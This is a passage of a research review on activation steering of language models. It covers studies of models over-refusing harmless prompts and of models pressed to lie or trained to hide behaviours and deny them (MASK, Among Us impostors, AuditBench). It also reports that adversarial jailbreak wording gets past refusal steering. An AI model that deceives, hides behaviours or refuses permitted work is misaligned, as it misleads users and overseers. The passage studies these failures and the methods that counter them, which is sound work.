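The full search tried up to eight different numbers of attention heads, eight strengths and every layer, then took the best score on the test words. For a 32-layer model, this means up to 2,048 combinations scored on 50 word pairs, so the middle row overstates accuracy. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations didn't reach half the accuracy that five examples gave. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Task vectors were more consistent in larger models, working reasonably well in all seven that had at least 13 billion parameters.

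The remaining technique, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose scores rise between an earlier layer and the last one. It changes the model's output scores but not its activations. Its developers had reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models and found that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose in two, stayed the same in five and fell in three. Llama 7B rose from 26% to 32%, but Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%, even though the researchers had picked the best settings for each model.

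A steering technique can therefore overfit to the model it was developed on, just as a patch can overfit to its tests. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' designs and one model's training stages, but found no pattern that explained the differences.

### Type annotations in two programming languages

The type-annotation experiment described at the start gave more encouraging results. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) studied five models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They edited programs by renaming variables, renaming types or deleting other annotations. None of these edits changes the correct answer, so it can be reliably taken from the original program. They made the vectors from hundreds of pairs of original and edited programs, then tested each model on 100 other edited programs, in which no type was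 the correct answer more than four times.

Lucchetti and Guha tested steering only on programs that the unsteered model got wrong. In TypeScript, steering five neighbouring layers corrected 50% to 60% of the predictions when the programs contained all kinds of edits, and up to 80% when only types had been renamed. These figures are for the layers that did best on the test programs, so chance probably inflated them somewhat. But a random vector did much worse, so a large part of the effect came from the vector's direction. The real vectors also did about as well on the test programs as on the programs used to make them, which suggests they hadn't overfitted to particular programs.

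Lucchetti and Guha steered predictions for Python code with vectors made from TypeScript, and vice versa. This worked nearly as well as using vectors from the same language. The two languages look different, but both let programmers mix typed and untyped code, and many of their types mean the same thing. The vectors apparently represent something about types that doesn't depend on either language's notation.

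By the definition of repair used here, these vectors are incomplete fixes, since 40% to 50% of the predictions stayed wrong on the full mix of edits. Some of those predictions may have been acceptable, though. A program can still pass its type checks if the model predicts `dict`, a general type for labelled data, where the programmer wrote the more specific `Config`. Steering corrected fewer predictions in the sets where more of the original "wrong" answers were acceptable in this way, with a correlation of −0.69. The test also contains no programs that the model already got right, so it can't show whether steering makes correct predictions wrong.

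### From multiple choice to free text

Most of the results so far come from the model's choice between two letters or its next word, but people usually want steering to change whole replies. Hao and colleagues tested whether vectors made from questions with lettered answers could do so in Llama 3 8B and 70B. On held-out questions from the same collection, the vectors worked at moderate strengths, up to about 2 in the 8B model and 6 in the 70B model. At higher strengths, the models began to produce gibberish.

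Hao and colleagues then wrote 540 new questions about nine behaviours, including honesty, power-seeking and political bias. Half offered two choices, such as following human instructions exactly or doing what the model thinks best. The others were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. Another copy of Llama 3 70B rated each reply for the behaviour and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings.

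The vectors had no clear effect on either kind of question in either model. Their failure on the two-choice questions suggests that longer replies weren't the only problem. But these questions had no lettered options and the model answered them in words, so a vector that had partly captured something about letters would have failed on both kinds. The published averages also combine all nine behaviours, which could hide a few vectors that worked.

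In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 workshop paper by Itamar Pres and others as finding that tests on single prompts systematically overestimate how well steering works. Herbster and colleagues therefore made and tested their own vectors with free text, including conversations of up to ten turns.

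### One honesty vector in four unfamiliar settings

Herbster and colleagues built their contrast set from 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the person affected asks about it. One version of the system prompt ends by telling the model to report truthfully, and the other tells it to deflect. The model wrote its own reply to each version. The researchers averaged the activations over the whole reply and trained a simple classifier to distinguish honest replies from dishonest ones. The classifier supplied the steering vector and a threshold along it.

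They compared plain steering with two forms of conditional steering that check each token separately and change its activation only if it lies on the dishonest side of a threshold. The target method moves the activation to a fixed point well inside the honest side, while the mirror method reflects it across the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0 and the fixed point is 10, the target method moves activations at −4 and −0.1 to 10. The mirror method, at a strength of 1, moves them to 4 and 0.1, so it hardly changes an activation that was barely on the wrong side.

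With the deflecting prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 24 out of 100 for honesty on 112 new scenarios, as graded by a language model that was told what each reply should disclose. The target method raised the score to 77, and the mirror method raised it to 62. With the truthful prompt and no steering, the model scored 93. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength using the same 112 scenarios, so the steered scores aren't from a held-out test. For the target method, they compared 1,120 combinations of 80 layers, seven strengths and two choices of which tokens to steer. By the bound from the previous section, luck would add at most about 18 points on average, so it can't explain a gain of 53.

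They then kept the settings fixed and moved to other tasks, which makes the following results much stronger evidence.

| Setting | What it measures | Unsteered | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | honest answers under pressure to lie | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us | games won by the honest side | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench | hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |
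| MASK, after harmful fine-tuning | honest answers under pressure to lie | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when pressed to lie, as many leading models did at the time. Steering with the target method cut the share of dishonest answers from 46.4% to 18.8%. Plain steering, with 77.1% honest answers, did nearly as well as conditional steering. The gains were largest on questions about facts the model knew or had been given, and smaller on questions about statistics. Steering also improved results on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B.

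In Among Us, a group of players tries to identify two impostors, who must lie to win. Steering only the impostors made the honest players win far more often, in 95% of games with the target method and 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty and say that neither of these conditional methods measurably reduces ability, but in their own results the target method cut Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 82.2 to 65.8. Its threshold was wrong for ordinary prompts, so it kept correcting activations that needed no correction. The honest players may therefore have won some games with the target method because the impostors played badly. The mirror method lowered the MMLU score by only about three points, so its 80% win rate is better evidence that honesty carried over to the game.

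*AuditBench* (2026) consists of models that developers have trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it. An investigating agent questions each model and tries to identify the behaviour. The range in the table covers both steering methods and two groups of these models. AuditBench came with its own honesty vectors, made separately for each model, at a strength chosen to draw out confessions. With those vectors, the agent found only 35% to 39% of the behaviours, slightly fewer than with no steering. With Herbster's vector, the agent found more than twice as many, even though that vector came from the original Llama before anyone had trained it to hide anything. Herbster and colleagues credit both their contrast set and their way of applying the vector, but they changed the two together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

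The last row of the table uses a Llama model that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The vector from the original model worked almost as well on the altered one. Together with the AuditBench results, this suggests that a vector can keep working after at least some changes to a model's weights. Moving to a different model family still requires a new search, as Herbster and colleagues found that the best layers differed between Llama and Qwen.

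Honesty also held up over five turns of questioning in 20 scenarios where the steered model was trying to conceal several parts of a failure. A similar vector for compassion held up over ten turns, though under plain steering the replies became less coherent and more repetitive. Where the vector was applied mattered more than the number of turns. The target method's honesty score on the main scenarios fell from 77 to 42 when Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens the model wrote and not the prompt.

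These are the strongest transfer results for steering discussed here, but they don't amount to a repair. Almost a fifth of the MASK answers were still dishonest, and the method with the highest honesty score caused the larger drop on MMLU.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Even a vector that transfers may not be worth using if a written instruction works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two small Gemma models, using 500 concepts at each of four layers. The task was to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a reply while still following the user's instruction. A language model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

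The comparison was fair to steering. For each concept, it used five of ten sampled instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five to score it. Prompting still performed best, followed by fine-tuning. One trained steering method came close to both, but most steering methods, including plain difference of means, fell further behind.

Prompting is nearly ideal for putting a named concept into a reply, because the instruction can name the concept. The type-annotation failures are harder to describe. Lucchetti and Guha compared steering with a prompt containing two examples of the task, and steering almost always corrected more predictions. But two examples make a modest prompt, and in Da Silva's experiments five examples usually beat the vectors meant to replace them. Prompting is also weak when the prompt itself causes the failure, as in Herbster's scenarios, because a developer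 can't rely on a truthful system prompt that someone else can replace.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches by training steering to reproduce the activations that a prompt would cause. It compares several such methods on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Methods that steered every layer could closely match a prompt's activations at a given layer with vectors pointing in quite different directions. Matching the activations therefore doesn't identify a single correct vector, just as passing the tests didn't identify the correct median patch.

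The closest comparison for fine-tuning is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which also used MASK. Fine-tuning guided by detectors that read the model's activations raised Qwen3-14B's share of honest answers from 47% to 63% with one type of detector and to 70% with another. The researchers saved the model at many points during training and kept the version with the highest MASK score among those that retained at least 95% of the original performance on general tests. MASK was therefore part of the tuning, whereas Herbster and colleagues had fixed their settings before using it.

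Fine-tuning and steering produced gains of similar size. The better fine-tuned version gained 23 points, and the mirror method gained 22 while keeping 96% of Llama's MMLU score. The target method gained 28 but kept only 80%, so it would have failed the 95% rule on that exam. The models and their starting points differ, so these results don't establish which approach is better, but steering is at least competitive here. According to Herbster and colleagues, an earlier attempt by Wang and others cut dishonest answers by only about 15%, compared with 60% for the target method. How a vector is made and applied can evidently matter as much as whether one uses steering or fine-tuning.

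Prompting and fine-tuning often achieve more than steering, but it isn't known whether they also lose less when the prompts change. *AxBench* compares final scores on new instructions, not how far each method fell from its score on the prompts used to tune it, and a method can finish last without having lost the most. Other fixes also do worse in new settings. About a fifth of the code patches that passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own tests failed the hidden ones, and fine-tuning on financial advice undid some of the honesty that Llama had acquired in training.

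### Which changes predict failure

Whether steering works on a new prompt seems to depend less on how the prompt looks than on what causes the model's error. Python and TypeScript have different notation, but the same kinds of edit mislead a model in both. A prompt that demands lies, a game that rewards them and training to conceal a behaviour look very different, but in each case the model has the relevant information and some reason not to share it. It is easier to explain results this way than to predict them. The vectors Hao tested had no clear effect on new questions, even though the questions concerned the same behaviours as the contrast sets.

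The most useful comparison is between Hao's results and Herbster's, because both teams tried to steer Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters towards honesty. Hao and colleagues took activations at the letter of an answer that they had supplied, while Herbster and colleagues averaged activations over full replies that the model had written itself. Herbster's method is closer to how people use the vector, and it doesn't involve answer letters. I think this is the most likely reason that Herbster's vector transferred and Hao's didn't, given how strongly letters affected steering in Tan's experiments.

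But the tests also differ. Herbster's scenarios pressured the model to lie, which left plenty of room for improvement, while it may already answer ordinary questions honestly.

A change of model is a more reliable warning sign that steering may fail. Settings that work in one model family often fail in another, so switching families requires a new search for settings and a new held-out test. Fine-tuned versions of the same model are a partial exception, at least when steering for honesty.

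Differences in the unsteered model's behaviour only weakly predicted failure in Tan's experiments, though they are easy to measure before steering. Low agreement within the contrast set is a better reason to doubt that steering will work, because behaviours that are hard to steer on familiar questions tend to stay hard to steer when the instructions change. High agreement is weaker evidence that steering will work, since a shared artefact can also produce it.

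The engineer who wants her model to keep its correct answers has a contrast set of lettered endings, the kind that transferred badly. Her vector may well work on new four-option questions but do little when a user disputes an answer written in prose. She could make a second vector from the model's own full replies to challenges, then compare the two on disputes that weren't used to make either one.

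## Evidence from prompts close to the repaired failure

A steering vector that works in new settings can still fail on prompts very similar to the ones it was meant to fix. GenProg's faulty patch to the student's median program failed in the same way, on inputs close to the one that had exposed the bug. The equivalent check for steering is to take a prompt that used to cause the failure and test others that share its purpose, structure or wording.

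PatchBench does this for jailbreaks. Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods, which they call "activation patching", although that term usually means copying activations from one run into another.

### Confirmed failures and their neighbours

A steering method has nothing to fix when a model already refuses a prompt, so Canesse and colleagues first collected prompts that had definitely drawn harmful replies. They gathered 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, discarded duplicates and unclear cases, and tested eight open models on the remaining 15,314. WildGuard, a classifier that labels replies as harmful or as refusals, identified 6,380 replies that gave harmful help. A language model ranked these by how useful they would be to someone who meant harm. The researchers then read the top 200 replies for each model and kept 50 of them, for a total of 400 confirmed failures across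 the eight models.

Another language model, Mistral Large, wrote the 29 neighbours of each failure. The 19 harmful ones are ten paraphrases, two translations (one into French and one into Spanish), and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar. Five of the ten harmless ones keep the structure of the original request, and the other five reuse its alarming words.

Suppose a user asks for five ways to break into a parked car without setting off the alarm. A harmless prompt with the same structure might ask for five ways to cool a parked car without running the engine, and refusing it is structural over-refusal. A harmless prompt with some of the same words might ask why car alarms so often fail to stop a break-in, and refusing it is lexical over-refusal.

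PatchBench scores each steered model on correction and preservation. Correction is the percentage of harmful prompts (the original and its 19 variants) that the model refuses. Preservation is the percentage of harmless neighbours that it does not refuse.

### Four ways of steering towards refusal

AST is plain steering with a refusal vector. The contrast set contains two copies of each harmless prompt, one followed by the opening of a refusal and the other by the opening of a helpful reply.

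CAST is Lee and colleagues' conditional steering method, used here with the same vector and strength as AST. Canesse and colleagues fitted its harmful-prompt detector to 1,500 pairs, each containing one harmful prompt and one ordinary instruction.

AdaSteer, which Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, introduced, uses two vectors and sets their strengths separately for every prompt:

$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_r + \lambda_c v_c$$

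The vector $v_r$ pushes towards refusal, and $v_c$ pushes back towards compliance. Their strengths, $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_c$, are linear functions of the activation's position, fitted to examples. The strength $\lambda_r$ increases as a prompt's activation gets further from those of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and $\lambda_c$ increases as the activation becomes more like those of harmless prompts.

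AlphaSteer has no detector and no fixed vector. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, multiply the activation by a matrix $\Delta$ and add the result:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

The matrix $\Delta$ is chosen so that $\Delta h$ is close to zero for a sample of harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones. Suppose that activations have two numbers and that every harmless prompt in the sample has an activation of the form $(x, 0)$. The matrix can then multiply $r$ by half the second number. With $\lambda$ set to 1, this adds nothing to a harmless prompt's activation at (3, 0) and adds all of $r$ to a harmful one's at (1, 2). But it adds half of $r$ for a new harmless prompt at (3, 1), because the second number is not zero. The protection therefore covers only harmless prompts that resemble the sample.

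### Correction and collateral damage

Canesse and colleagues tested these methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and then on Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Each cell below shows the correction score, then the preservation score. A model that refused everything would score 100 / 0.

| Model | No steering | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
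| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 79.7 / 74.8 |

Every method made every model refuse many more of the harmful prompts, but also more of the harmless ones. Preservation fell by between 3 and 70 points.

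The 70-point loss came from AST on Gemma 4B. Judged on correction alone, this was one of the best results in the table, with a rise from 18.2 to 87.1. Each of the 50 failures had 20 harmful prompts, so Gemma refused 689 more of the 1,000. But preservation fell from 98.8 to 28.4, which means Gemma also refused 352 more of the 500 harmless neighbours. With steering, Gemma refused about 84% of the harmful prompts it used to answer and about 71% of the harmless ones. These shares would have been equal if the vector had the same effect on every prompt, so it was only slightly selective.

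Sheng and colleagues produced a model even closer to one that refuses everything when, for comparison, they applied their refusal vector to every prompt. Llama 3.1 8B then blocked every jailbreak in their test but answered only 4% of the safe questions in XSTest, which are worded to sound unsafe. This model would rank first on a benchmark that counted only blocked jailbreaks. For much the same reason, Kali, which could only remove functionality, did as well as GenProg on tests of code patches.

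AST may have done poorly on Gemma partly because its steering strength was too high. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless prompts at several strengths, using a range of refusal vectors. Refusals of both rose as the strength increased. At high strengths the vectors behaved almost identically, while at moderate strengths some were more selective than others. On Llama 4 Scout, AST corrected far less than on the smaller models but kept preservation at 94.5, as one would expect from weaker steering. PatchBench tests only one strength per method and model, so its results don't show how much better AST would have done on Gemma at a lower one.

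### When a general exam misses the damage

Researchers often use a general exam such as MMLU to check a steered model for side effects. The next table shows the change in each model's MMLU score, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | −20.8 | −21.6 | −6.2 | −17.2 |
| CAST | −3.4 | −1.2 | −0.07 | −0.5 |
| AdaSteer | −2.5 | −11.9 | −5.8 | −4.0 |
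| AlphaSteer | −4.9 | −10.3 | −2.5 | −10.2 |

CAST's damage to Llama 8B barely shows on MMLU, unlike AST's damage to Gemma. Llama's MMLU score fell by 0.07 points, while preservation fell by 26.3. This is probably because MMLU questions rarely trigger the detector, so the model answers them almost as it would without steering. A developer who checked only correction and MMLU would conclude that CAST had fixed Llama without harming its other behavior.

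CAST is still much more selective than AST. Both use the same vector and strength, so the detector should account for nearly all the difference between them. On Gemma, CAST avoided about two thirds of AST's loss of preservation but lost about two fifths of its gain in correction. On Llama 8B, CAST avoided almost half the loss of preservation and lost only an eighth of the gain in correction.

A detector's performance also depends heavily on who fits it. In the experiments of Sheng and colleagues, CAST blocked 67% of jailbreaks on Qwen2.5 7B, up from 21% without steering, but the model got every mathematics problem wrong. They think the detector mistook the problems for harmful requests. When Zhao and colleagues tested CAST on the same model with a similar set of jailbreaks, it blocked 42%, compared with 41% without steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce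 toxic text, but the detector often failed to switch the steering on. This limited the reduction in toxicity, especially in Gemma 2 2B, though that model kept its abilities. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, CAST lowered the MMLU score and the fluency.

### Why the original tests looked better

The published tests of these methods showed little sign of such losses. Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. In one model, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. But the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, few of which would have resembled a jailbreak, and they came from Alpaca, the collection that also supplied the detector's harmless examples.

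The other two methods were tested on harder prompts. Sheng and colleagues found that AlphaSteer lowered Llama 8B's rate of full answers to XSTest's safe questions by only 1.2 points, from 92.4% to 91.2%. Zhao and colleagues used XSTest and a similar set, and found that AdaSteer raised the same model's rate from 94.4% to 97.9%. On PatchBench's neighbours, however, AlphaSteer lowered Llama 8B's preservation by 23 points and AdaSteer lowered it by 32.

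The kind of neighbouring prompt explains some of this, at least for AlphaSteer. Its losses on Llama 8B were mostly on harmless prompts structured like jailbreaks, with little over-refusal triggered by alarming words. XSTest mainly tests for over-refusal of the second kind, so it would have missed most of these losses. The pattern fits AlphaSteer's design, because a harmless request in the format of a jailbreak may lie well outside the sample of harmless prompts that the matrix protects.

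Other methods failed differently. AdaSteer's losses on Llama 8B included substantial lexical over-refusal, which was unexpected given the XSTest results. CAST's losses were mainly structural on Llama 8B and mainly lexical on Gemma. AST lost heavily on both structural and lexical neighbours in several models.

Differences in how the methods were fitted may matter as much as differences in the tests. Canesse and colleagues reimplemented all four methods with their own training data. Zhao and colleagues had calibrated AdaSteer's steering towards compliance on harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused, from a collection built to provoke such refusals. Canesse and colleagues used more general harmless prompts, which may have left AdaSteer less able to prevent the model from wrongly refusing the difficult ones.

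### What the two scores leave out

The correction score combines results on the original prompt and its variants. The original is one of 20 prompts, so a model could still answer all 50 original prompts confirmed as failures and score 95. The score also groups paraphrases with translations and spelling changes, so a vector that failed only in French and Spanish would score 90.

Before steering, the models already refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts. Since the originals are all confirmed failures, these refusals must come almost entirely from the variants. In the terms used for code, the variants that a model already refused lie outside $I_{bug}$. Excluding them lowers the measured fix rate. For example, AlphaSteer's correction score on Gemma is 65.8, but it fixed only about 58% of the harmful prompts that the model answered before steering, assuming that no earlier refusals turned into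 answers.

The preservation score has a different weakness. Any reply that isn't a refusal counts as preserved, even if it is useless. *OPIUM* (2026), which proposes a steering method meant to reduce over-refusal, distinguishes full answers to harmless prompts from safe but partial ones. With this method, Qwen2.5 7B gave full answers to 61% of the prompts and at least partial answers to 94%, but counting non-refusals would have produced only the 94% figure.

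PatchBench shows signs of the same problem. On Mistral 7B, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer both preserved about 96% of the harmless neighbours, yet the model's MMLU score fell by more than ten points. The model still answered harmless prompts, but some of its answers were probably worse.

WildGuard classified each reply as a refusal or not, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of 202 replies. It missed 11 of the 78 refusals they identified and wrongly flagged four other replies. True correction is therefore probably a little higher than measured, and true preservation a little lower. Canesse and colleagues argue that this bias affects all the methods equally, but 202 replies spread over several models and methods are too few to be sure. WildGuard was also used to select the failures and tune the methods, so a method could in principle have adapted to the classifier's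 mistakes, as GenProg's patches exploited faulty test scripts.

To check whether Mistral Large's choice of neighbours had affected the results, the researchers had GPT-4o write a new set. Most of the averages moved by less than two points, but CAST's average preservation fell from 80.3 to 73.9. Individual results moved more. AlphaSteer's correction on Mistral 7B rose from 73.2 to 82.6, moving it from behind AdaSteer to ahead of it. The results have no error bars, and all the neighbours come from just 50 failures per model. If the ten harmless neighbours of each failure were always preserved or lost together, a preservation score near 70 would have a standard error of about six points. Gaps of a few points between methods are therefore safer to ignore, but chance can't explain the losses of 26 and 70 points.

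If anything, the tuning gave the methods an advantage. The researchers chose the settings using prompts that were not in the test but came from the same four groups: original failures, harmful variants and both kinds of harmless neighbour.

### Steering in the opposite direction

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested steering on a kind of prompt they had not used for tuning. Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, such as one for instructions on making a realistic prop knife for a play, and they tried five steering methods to reduce these refusals in four models.

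They tuned each method to make the model answer more harmless prompts that sound harmful while still refusing harmful ones. They then measured how often the model answered harmless prompts from the tuning collection and from an unfamiliar, harder one. They checked safety with ordinary harmful requests and with adversarial ones, which are written to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives the percentages before and after steering with a mean-difference vector.

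| Model | Harmless, familiar: answered | Harmless, unfamiliar: answered | Harmful, ordinary: safe reply | Harmful, adversarial: safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 43 → 58 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 52 → 86 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 64 → 95 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 35 → 54 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Steering clearly reduced over-refusal, and the benefit carried over to unfamiliar prompts. The two larger models improved even more on those prompts, probably because there was more over-refusal to remove. Scores on MMLU and a set of mathematics problems changed little, except under one method, which badly damaged Qwen. Safety on ordinary harmful requests mostly held up, although some methods lowered it by seven to ten points in the Llama models.

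Resistance to adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. Goyal and Daumé examined the activations and found that adversarial wording moves a harmful request's activation towards those of harmless requests. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also affects disguised harmful ones.

Adding ordinary harmful requests and their refusals to the contrast set did not prevent the loss of adversarial safety. Goyal and Daumé report similar losses in the version of their study that left these examples out. Llama 3.1 8B, steered with a mean-difference vector, lost 28 points of adversarial safety in both versions. The steered models had passed a test of refusing harmful requests, but that test covered only easy cases.

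The same thing happened when Goyal and Daumé steered models away from an unrelated failure, that of answering from training memory when a supplied text contradicted it. The steered models followed relevant texts more often and could still answer from memory when there was no text, but irrelevant passages misled them more easily.

PatchBench found that steering towards refusal made models refuse some harmless prompts, and Goyal and Daumé found that steering away from refusal made them answer some harmful ones. In both cases, the affected prompts had activations close to those of the prompts the researchers wanted to change. Reducing one kind of error can also increase the other. On Qwen2.5 7B, *OPIUM* compared its method with a standard refusal vector, which cut harmful answers from 32.5% to 14.1% but also cut full answers to harmless prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%. The new method raised full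 answers above their original rate, but harmful answers rose to 27.5%, reversing nearly three quarters of the reduction achieved by the standard vector.

### The closest results to a repair

None of the methods met the definition of a repair on any model, since each left the model answering some harmful prompts and refusing some harmless ones it used to answer. AlphaSteer on Qwen 3B came closest. It raised correction to 92.5 and lowered preservation by only 4.4 points, or about 22 of the 500 harmless neighbours. The result hardly changed with GPT-4o's neighbours. AlphaSteer also lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly five points, so the damage extended beyond prompts near the failure.

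AdaSteer did best on Gemma 4B, where it corrected as much as AST and kept preservation at 86.7, compared with 28.4 for AST. On Mistral 7B, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer were the most selective methods, but with either one the model still answered about a quarter of the harmful prompts, and its MMLU score fell by more than ten points.

On Llama 8B, even AlphaSteer, the least disruptive method, made the model refuse more than a quarter of the harmless neighbours, though it had nearly succeeded on Qwen. On Llama 4 Scout, it had the highest correction of the four methods but the lowest preservation. A method's good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, even when the kinds of neighbour are the same.

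## Evidence from following each decision before and after steering

PatchBench reports how many prompts a steered model refuses, which is a binary outcome. When a model can choose among several actions, steering can also replace one mistake with another. Li and Li used a procedure they call SAKIKO to compare individual decisions before and after steering in a task with four possible actions. They steered seven open models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters and asked which results counted as repairs.

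### Choosing when to call a tool

The task comes from *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a set of 3,652 questions for models that can use tools such as a flight search. Ross and colleagues used a language model to adapt questions from an older benchmark. The tested model can call a tool, ask the user for missing information, say that it cannot help, or answer directly. It should ask if the question leaves out a detail that the tool requires, and decline if no available tool can do what the user wants. Answering directly is always wrong, because every question needs a tool.

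The benchmark supplies a written answer for each of the four actions, and the model's decision is the action whose answer it gives the highest probability. The model never writes its own reply, and no tool runs.

Li and Li sorted each model's errors by the right action and the action the model chose instead. In one common error, the model should have declined but called a tool. They fitted a separate steering vector and detector for each kind of error they targeted. The detector is a simple classifier that reads the activation of the prompt's last token and estimates how likely the model is to make that error. If the estimate passes a threshold, the model runs the question again with the vector added at an earlier layer.

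### Five outcomes for Phi-3.5-mini

The detectors for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, flagged 293 decisions on the 548 test questions, of which 200 were errors and 93 were correct. Each flagged decision had one of five outcomes.

| Before steering | After steering | Decisions | Effect on the number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Same error | 47 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 107 | +107 |
| Wrong | Different error | 46 | 0 |
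| Right | Still right | 41 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 52 | −52 |

Steering corrected 107 of Phi's wrong answers and made 52 of its right answers wrong, a net gain of 55. This raised the number of correct answers from 264 to 319 and accuracy from 48% to 58%. Accuracy would have risen by the same amount if steering had corrected 55 errors and introduced none.

Steering broke 52 of the 93 correct decisions that the detectors flagged, or 55.9%. Those 52 were 19.7% of Phi's 264 correct decisions. The second percentage is lower only because the detectors left the other 171 correct decisions unsteered.

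Stricter detectors would not have solved the problem. The detectors assigned about the same confidence to correct decisions that steering made wrong as to those that stayed correct. When Li and Li considered only decisions flagged with at least 90% confidence, steering still made more than half of the correct ones wrong.

In an example from the study, steering makes the model ask for more information instead of searching for flights. This change can have three of these outcomes, depending on the user's request. If the user never gave a departure city, the change corrects an error. If the user wanted a flight's current status, which the search tool can't provide, the model should have declined, so steering replaces one error with another. If the user had given every detail, the search was right and steering introduces an error. Li and Li offer this as an illustration and do not report how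 many of Phi's changes took this form.

The five outcomes also don't distinguish minor errors from serious ones. An unnecessary question makes the user send one more message, while a search with an invented departure city could lead to the wrong booking. Some of the 46 replaced errors may therefore be improvements in practice, and some of the 52 broken decisions may do little harm.

### When a net gain becomes a net loss

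An intervention that corrects a share $c$ of errors and breaks a share $k$ of correct decisions changes accuracy by $(1-a)c - ak$, where $a$ is the accuracy beforehand. This is Ook Lee's formula for disputed answers, which Reitich (2026) applies in *Correction and Corruption* to extra model calls that revise an earlier answer. Accuracy rises only if it starts below $c/(c+k)$. Steering corrected 107 of Phi's 284 errors ($c$ = 37.7%) and broke 19.7% of its correct decisions ($k$), so the break-even point is about 66%. Phi started at 48% and gained ten points. With the same rates, a model that started at 80% would lose about eight. A better model would probably have different rates, but the risk of a loss at high starting accuracy matters because people often want to steer models that already get most things right.

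Accuracy before and after an intervention isn't enough to work out how often it corrects errors and how often it breaks correct answers. In Reitich's example, GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 mathematics problems, and its score fell from 191 to 183. It may have corrected none of its nine errors and broken eight correct answers, or corrected all nine and broken 17.

Li and Li's repeated runs show that this is a practical problem. They ran the whole procedure on Phi with five random seeds, choosing new thresholds and strengths for three of them. The net gain stayed between 53 and 67, while the number of broken decisions ranged from 16 to 52. Even a rerun with the same code, seed and settings flagged 243 decisions instead of 293 and broke 44. The reason isn't in the surviving records.

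### Would any push have worked?

Adding any vector of the same length might correct some wrong decisions, so a gain after steering doesn't prove that the vector's direction caused it. Li and Li therefore repeated the steering with controls. They used a random vector of the same length to test whether direction matters, the reversed vector to test whether sign matters, and the original vector at a different layer to test whether location matters. The table gives the net gain in correct decisions for three models.

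| Direction added | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted vector | +55 | +79 | +12 |
| Random | +14 | +25 (mean of 10) | +29 (mean of 20) |
| Reversed | +14 | +16 | +19 |
| Fitted vector, wrong layer | +3 | – | – |

On Mistral-7B, 17 of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the fitted vector. Reporting only the +12 would have credited the vector with an effect that most random directions also produced. Llama 3.1 8B failed the same check, with up to five of 20 random directions matching the fitted vector. Both results come from secondary records. Li and Li suspect a problem with how they estimated those vectors, so a better vector may exist for either model.

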